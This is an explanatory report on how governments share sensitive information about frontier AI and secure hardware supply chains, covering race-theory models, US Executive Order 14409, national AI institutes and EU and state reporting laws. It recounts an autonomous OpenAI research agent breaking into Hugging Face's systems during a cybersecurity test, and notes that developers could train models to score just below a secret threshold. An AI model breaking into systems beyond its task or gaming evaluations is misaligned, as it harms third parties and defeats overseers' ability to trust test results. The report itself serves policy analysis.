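# How governments share sensitive information about AI progress and secure AI supply chains together

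## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and what it is built from

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models and keep much of what they learn secret. Governments want some of that knowledge because a model that writes software can also find and exploit flaws in software. They also depend on a supply chain for the hardware that every model needs, and no country alone controls its chips, machines and materials. States that cooperate on AI security therefore tell each other what the models can do, and they monitor, protect and sometimes restrict the supply of hardware.

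*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for model size or training compute. This definition stays current as the technology advances, but nobody outside the companies can be sure which models it covers until someone has tested them. US policy uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model that passes a classified threshold of cyber capability under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

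### How a frontier model is made

Developers need compute, the computing capacity used to train or run AI, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Compute comes from specialised chips, which fill large data centres and use a great deal of electricity. Some steps in making those chips have so few suppliers that losing one supplier would stop or slow every later step. Developers also need data for the model to learn from, and algorithms, the procedures by which it learns.

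The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. When the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's artificial neurons. These strengths are numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

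Post-training then prepares the raw model for use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward good outputs, alternating this training with tests until the results meet their specification. They add tools, filters and an interface. They can release the model as an online service, keeping the weights on the company's computers, or as an open-weight model that anyone can download.

An outside government can learn less about AI progress from counting chips than it once could. By early 2026, more of the gains were coming from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while answering than from size alone. Most outsiders also cannot afford to check the work by repeating it. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion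 by 2027.

### What companies know and governments do not

The developer sees the model at each of these stages, while most outsiders see it only at release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests. They disclose only part of this, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property.

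The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders can learn about a product on the market from sources such as user reports, press coverage and independent research. None of these exist for an internal model, although it may run with fewer safeguards and with wide access to the company's own systems. The paper compares this with nuclear power, where US regulators keep inspectors on site, and with medicines, whose makers must file trial plans and results before sale. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, estimated that in early 2026 the top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public models.

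Such knowledge can arise within days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, said that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. "Critical" here means, among other things, that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI chose to announce the finding before it released the model in September. A government that learned about AI only from products on sale would have found out weeks later.

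Governments also know things that companies do not. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the US government should share its intelligence and its long experience of cybersecurity with AI developers. A company can measure how well its model breaks into a network, but it is badly placed to discover which foreign intelligence service is planning to steal the model.

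The main actors are these:

- **AI companies**, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the models and hold most of the facts about them.
- **Intelligence agencies**, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), gather secrets abroad and help defend their own country's networks.
- **National AI institutes** are government bodies that test advanced AI, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, which dates from 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.
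- **Trade ministries**, such as the US Department of Commerce, decide which chips and other controlled goods may leave the country.
- **The Five Eyes** is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### Five kinds of sensitive information

Information about AI progress falls into five kinds: measured dangerous capabilities, training methods, model weights and their security, incidents and misuse, and the size and timing of planned projects. These carry quite different risks.

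Measured dangerous capabilities are the results of testing a model for harmful skills. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges in a suite that uses real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 17%. Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges. The developer usually has such results first, followed by outside testers and national AI institutes. Defenders gain most from them, because a bank or hospital can use them to judge how quickly it must repair its systems. The harm from disclosure depends on how much detail is shared. An attacker can learn little from a percentage except which model is worth stealing, but the full record of a test on real software may contain a working attack on an unrepaired flaw.

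Training methods specify which data, algorithms and rewards a developer uses to train a model, and in what order. Often only the developer knows them, and a leak would mainly benefit a rival company or a foreign AI programme. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. A good method can fit into a short document, and the leak can't be undone once a competitor has read it. Governments need this knowledge less than they need test results, though some of it helps them judge whether a sudden gain will last or spread.

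Model weights are the product itself, so a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole development effort and can strip out the safeguards. Governments seldom need the weights, but they do need to know how well a company guards them. In 2024 the research organisation RAND set out five security levels, from one that deters hobbyists to one that would withstand the most capable state attackers. AI Frontiers found it impossible to say exactly where each company stood, although Google had described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second level. The details, which a company's security staff hold, could let a government agency help close security gaps, but they would also show a spy where those gaps are.

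Information about AI incidents and misuse is often split between organisations. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was. The agent turned out to come from OpenAI, whose models had been trying to complete a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the main driver of the intrusion was a research model that existed only inside OpenAI. Hugging Face therefore had the traces of the break-in, while OpenAI had the evidence of its cause. Other developers and likely victims benefit from hearing about such incidents early, but a company that reports one risks lawsuits, penalties and embarrassment, and too much detail can help imitators. Using public information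 up to August 2026, Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Company leaders know the size and timing of their planned projects: how much compute they are assembling, when a training run will start and when they expect it to finish. Their chip suppliers and data-centre partners know parts of this. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large computing clusters to the government, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Early notice gives testers and defenders time to prepare for a model before it exists, but the same information would also be valuable to competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that news of a company moving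 much of its compute to internal research could push others to speed up. It recommends publishing summaries or delaying publication, and giving the sensitive figures only to regulators and trusted auditors.

The information AI companies already share with each other suggests which kinds they will resist sharing with governments. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what the agreement covers: vulnerabilities, threats to the models, and capabilities of concern. There is no separate category for training recipes or project plans. The Forum also warns that participants stop sharing when they fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or the loss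 of a competitive advantage. This is a reason to expect that companies will give governments commercially valuable information only if it is strongly protected or the law compels them to.

### Secrecy, access and joint action

Who may share information about frontier AI depends on whether it is classified, commercially secret or public. A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security, and only people with the right clearance may then see it. A commercial secret belongs to a company, which protects it through contracts and the courts. Public information is available to everyone, including attackers, and cannot be withdrawn. A single model can involve all three kinds. The company may publish the model's score on a well-known hacking test but keep the recipe that produced it as a trade secret, while the score at which the NSA would designate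 the model a covered frontier model is classified. An official who wants to brief an ally about that model has to follow two sets of rules, and either the government or the company can refuse permission.

Governments can share information, share access to models, or coordinate action. Sharing information means handing over a finding, such as a test result or a warning. Sharing access means letting someone else use or test a model, usually without giving them the weights. Coordinating action means timing or dividing work among several parties, for instance so that software makers fix a flaw before news of it spreads. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for all three. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, developers may give the government early access to a model, and a clearinghouse is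 to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to share research findings and model access, and to test models jointly, according to the AI Security Institute.

These forms of cooperation carry different risks. Once information is shared, the recipient has it permanently. A company can log, limit and end access to a model, but while access lasts, the recipient can ask the model questions that the owner never considered. Coordinated action can succeed with very little disclosure, since a hospital can install a patch without knowing which model found the flaw.

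### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

These distinctions became urgent as models got better at hacking. The UK institute measures this ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, based on how long they would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported, and the models of that spring exceeded the trend.

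On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes giving the model to a group of large technology and finance firms and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the task would take a person 20 hours, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

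Governments acted within weeks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and access to Anthropic's models was restricted that month. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told business leaders, in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), to expect a transformation of attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, after a delay that the US government had requested, according to the broadcaster DW. The Hugging Face break-in also became public that month.

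Also in July, the AI Security Institute reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump Mythos Preview made. If they do keep pace, restricted access will give defenders a head start of only months.

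The next jump came with Astra, which OpenAI released in September as its first model at the Critical level. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a company network that the institute's engineers had built with no deliberate way in. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was on watch, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights than to what a customer could do with the public product.

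## When sharing information about AI progress lowers risk and when it raises it

Sharing information about AI progress may slow a race between governments or speed it up, depending on the information and how the recipient responds. A government that learns its rival is far behind can slow down and test more carefully, while one that learns its rival is close may take less care so that it can stay ahead. Economists and political scientists study these reactions with models of a technology race in which each competitor, whether a company or a state, is a single decision-maker that can go faster by taking less care.

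### The case for sharing

One reason to share information about AI progress is that a state that doesn't know how far its rival has got has to guess. It will guess high if it thinks underestimating the rival would be worse than overestimating it. What it can observe is often ambiguous. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that hedging which seems reasonable to one side looks like aggression to the other. A large new data centre, for instance, could serve a cloud business or a military programme, and a cautious defence planner will prepare for the military one.

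The next premise is that fear makes rivals go faster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to delay. His colleagues' calculations made ignition look improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise says that Washington and Beijing now both know the most advanced AI would be unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*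 (2026) says that racing also worsens the secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. When they looked for other patterns among the 338 participants, they found that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had just chosen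 it. These patterns need to be replicated, since the researchers found them only after the planned tests had failed. They also don't show that secrecy is to blame, because every player could see what the opponent had done. If anything, seeing a rival take risks encouraged players to do the same.

The last premise is that accurate information calms a rival down. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built up its own force in response. In 1961, when it had 40 such missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing its true capabilities. But the discovery in 1961 removed the original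 reason for the US buildup without ending it, and the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

### Trading safety for speed

The best-known argument that information can make a race more dangerous comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe them:

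- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ.
- **Safety level** is how much care a team takes, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- **Enmity** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity.

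Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the laggard overtake. Call the leader's safety level s, the capability gap Δ and the enmity e. To win, the laggard must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of slightly less than s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader succeeds times the value the laggard puts on that success. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

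(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level that meets this condition, so its safety is the gap divided by the enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues derive it as a special case of their model.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it stays behind. To overtake, it would have to drop its safety below 0.2, which would make its expected payoff slightly less than 0.2. If the gap were 0.5 or more, the leader could take full precautions. If the gap stayed at 0.2 but the enmity were 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. Safety is lowest when two hostile rivals learn that they are level, because if either took any precautions, the other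 could pull ahead.

With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, and sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 + e. Weak teams take the biggest risks, so a very unsafe team wins only when both teams are weak. With no information, neither team knows even its own capability, and both choose the same safety level. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies now test their models throughout development, so the no-information case describes them poorly, and the relevant comparison for governments is between private and public information.

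Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all their possible capabilities. The higher µ is, the more capability matters in the race and the less corner-cutting does.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

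According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other. This is too sweeping, because public information is safer than private information in the first row of the table. When cutting corners matters a lot and enmity is moderate, a team takes more risk if it can't see its rival's progress.

### How luck changes the result

In the original model, by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, which matters less as a quantity they call decisiveness increases. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60% of the time at a decisiveness of 2, 77% at 6, and 98% at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the same as the original.

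Whether sharing information lowers risk depends on decisiveness. In the main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When decisiveness is high, a small cut in safety can settle the race, so two states that know they are level will cut corners. When luck plays a large part, the same cut adds little to the chance of winning, and both quickly return to safer work. States that can't see each other's progress change their behavior less as luck matters more, because they don't know whether the race is close.

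Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the race looked winnable, and the United States spent far more on speed relative to safety. When Sputnik was launched in October 1957, the United States learned that it had a close rival in space, and it hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but a government can't use them to determine where the line falls between sharing that lowers risk and sharing that raises it.

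Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how fast and how certain competitors expect progress to be. In 2023, they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that hype could make a race more dangerous. Progress has since been much faster, as the rapid rise in models' hacking ability shows. By the researchers' reasoning, the AI race has moved towards the range where news of a close race does the most harm.

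### Safety methods, hazards and who is ahead

The models so far deal only with information about who is ahead. Its effect depends on the size of the gap and on how hostile the countries are to each other. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. Telling such a country that it is behind should do little harm. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the same line of research links a larger gap between bitter rivals to more risk. This is the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a larger gap always makes the leader safer. A leader can also persuade a laggard to stay out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares other technical discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue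 the dangerous one. When the rewards for being first are high, this bargain holds only for some sizes of gap.

Information about safety methods changes how much protection a team gets for the speed it gives up. Armstrong and colleagues did not study this, but the effects follow from the rules of their model. In the earlier example, the chance of disaster was 60%. If both teams receive a method that makes every precaution 50% more effective, the leader gives up the same amount of speed as before and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A method that instead prevents one disaster in ten, however careless the team is and without slowing it down, would lower the chance to 54% if nobody changed their behaviour. But it also makes cutting corners less dangerous for the laggard, so the leader has to lower its own safety level from 0.4 to about 0.29 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster rises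 to 64%. This problem disappears between friendly countries. At an enmity of 0.15, the leader takes full precautions with or without the method. In this model, allies therefore have little reason to withhold safety methods from each other, while hostile rivals should prefer to share methods that make precautions more effective.

Information about hazards helps defenders, but it can also reveal who is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning leads defenders to act, for example by repairing vulnerable software. It also gives a rival reason to think the company has made progress, since advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival may then speed up, even though it believes the warning. Advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they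 stay silent more often.

In Ding's worked example, 18% of the advanced companies with a dangerous finding issue a public warning, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches somewhat fewer defenders and that the rival cannot see. Reporting rises to 31% among advanced companies and 33% among the others, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much as before, but still by only 0.16 percentage points. These results depend on numbers that Ding chose for illustration, and the benefit depends on the channel not leaking. Rewards for public warnings also need a limit, because although a company that warns only to prevent an accident always lowers the risk, companies that are rewarded too generously will issue warnings even when the harm from the rival's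 response outweighs the benefit of the repairs.

There is little direct evidence of how companies react to such news. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's plans. In another case, rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere did prompt OpenAI to act. It reported that within days of hearing them, it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

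### One winner, fixed capability and honest reports

A race with a single winner gives competitors the strongest reason to cut corners, but AI may not be such a race. Several companies earn money from frontier models at the same time, and a company that goes second can learn from the first one's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads companies to release too early, but that companies may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. If leaders came to believe this, enmity would matter less and news that a rival was close would alarm them less.

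Most of the models also have only two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the US–China race, lists this as a limitation because private companies and smaller states also take part. In the first row of the table, going from two teams to five in Armstrong and colleagues' model raises the chance of disaster under public information from 67% to 83%, because a leader with four rivals is more likely to have one close behind.

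The assumption that capability is fixed is harder to defend, because a real competitor can respond to bad news by hiring people and buying chips, and it may learn from the information itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic programme by a year or two. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that more resources always bring advanced AI forward, but can make it more or less dangerous depending on the size of the market.

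*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its two companies continuously choose how fast to advance, and both earn profits until a disaster occurs. The risk depends on how far the leading company has moved beyond what safety research can handle. The companies can race at full speed or keep to the slower pace of safety research. If both keep to the slower pace, a company that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival notices. If safety research advances at half of full speed and new models stay hidden for two months, roughly the estimate for the top companies in early 2026, that lead is worth one month of full-speed work.

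Whether openness helps depends on the level of risk. The model has two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the pace of safety research as a share of full speed, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant. If it is below 0.5, the companies race however open they are. Between 0.5 and 1, a truce can hold only if each company sees the other's progress soon enough. Above 1, a truce can hold even if they see it after a long delay. Openness doesn't guarantee a truce, because racing remains a stable outcome at any delay.

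This result differs from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* mainly because of timing. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by reducing safety. When competitors can keep adjusting, each can respond to the same news by slowing down if the other does too. A government deciding whether to reveal its progress therefore needs to know whether its rival still has time to respond and wants to do so.

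Whether faster news of a rival's decisions lowers risk also depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop for good, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If each also suspects that the other would never stop, faster news has mixed effects. At a middling level of trust, it can at first make things worse, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Once the news is fast enough, stopping becomes worthwhile again.

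These models all assume that what a competitor learns about its rival is true. But states have reasons both to exaggerate their capabilities and to hide them. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength to make the United States give way, while South Africa hid its weapons to avoid isolation or retaliation. A government might understate its AI progress to avoid provoking a rival if it is ahead, or overstate it to discourage one if it is behind. A rival that expects this will discount any claim it cannot verify. Even true reports can mislead if the sender chooses which ones to release. In Ding's model every warning is accurate, but the rival still has to work out what it means when other companies issue no warning.

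## How a government learns what its own AI companies can do

A government can share only what it knows, and most information about frontier AI comes from private companies. The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to report what their models can do. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that had required them to report large training runs and computing clusters. Federal officials now depend mostly on companies' cooperation, while the European Union and two US states require some reporting by law.

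### Testing by agreement

The main civilian tester in the United States is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Its evaluators look for national security risks and can do some of the work in classified environments. There they can use secret information, such as details of weapons or real attack methods, that they could not load onto a company's computers.

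The administration has not published the terms of the 2026 agreements or said what would happen if a model did badly, so outsiders cannot tell how early the access comes or whether CAISI may share its results with an ally.

The UK AI Security Institute also works by consent and has no legal power to demand a model. Consent can still give it extensive access, as when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. But a company can refuse, or offer a version too late for the results to affect the release.

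### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Executive Order 14409 adds a separate scheme for models with advanced hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days from 2 June 2026 to build it.

Agencies had to start with a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests and the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of learning how close its model is to that threshold.

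The director of the NSA then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. In the order, "such a determination" could refer to setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. NIST helps to design the process and its centre holds the testing agreements with the companies, but the order does not name it among the director's advisers.

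Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government may therefore see a model well over a month before the public does, although news reports usually count the 30 days back from the public launch. Officials must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

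The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner.

All of this is voluntary. The order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) presents the result as an "early look" at powerful models without a licensing regime. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked from an agency would have to sue under a contract or another law. The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model that was weak at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would not cross it.

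### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July (Fortune, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the finished text with invited companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that uninvited companies still did not know what was in it.

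Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports details leaked by people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. During the review, only a limited number of government employees could use a model. They would keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone with access. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

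Two of these choices limit what the government will learn. The framework leaves out open-weight models, although they trail closed ones on cyber tasks by only months. Officials can download and test these models after release, but by then everyone else can too. The preference for nearly finished models also builds the scheme around releases, so it could miss an internal research model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

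How voluntary the scheme is in practice is disputed. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner infers that OpenAI restricted a model launch out of fear of being treated like Anthropic. He notes that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a wider release. OpenAI's announcement confirms the request but not the motive, though the company probably knew what had happened to Anthropic. Both episodes also came before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of how the administration uses its other powers and only indirectly of how the framework works.

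It is not clear how much the government has received through the framework. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with developers but did not name any company that had handed over an unreleased model. At the end of September, six companies signed another White House commitment, this one on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including whether the framework prevents model sharing with foreign governments. No published version had come to light by early December.

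### Secrecy and outside checks

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. If the test questions became public, they would end up in training data, and a high score would then reflect memorization as much as skill. Publishing the tests may also reveal which attack methods the NSA knows about.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake, whether it lets a dangerous model through or sends a harmless one to review. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as assessors. The centres' staff already work in secure facilities, and the centres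 do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. The agencies would still make the final decision.

This proposal answers most of the case for secrecy, because the assessors could check the tests without publishing them. But the Federation accepts that another step takes time and resources, and the government has a model for 30 days at most. The centres also depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the companies.

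The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for the framework than for the tests. Rules about who may log in to a model, or what a hospital must do to become a trusted partner, do not help anyone cheat on a benchmark. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and the only official reason for withholding the framework was that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its publication in September. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and invites regulatory capture. In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for a public framework in statute and,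 in the meantime, an unclassified answer about current policy, with a classified annex if necessary. Such an answer could also help allies, because a foreign government that wants to ask Washington for a test result cannot currently look up which nondisclosure rules cover it.

### Duties in law

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory, including for American companies that sell in Europe. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations of training compute, so the notice can arrive during training. Developers of models above that threshold must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines.

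A voluntary code of practice spells out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of release. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

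California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, one of the few duties that apply before a model is released. Theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model without triggering a report. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

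| Route | What the developer provides | When | Recipient | Passing it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Access for national security tests | Before and after release | CAISI and partner agencies | Terms of the 2026 agreements unpublished |
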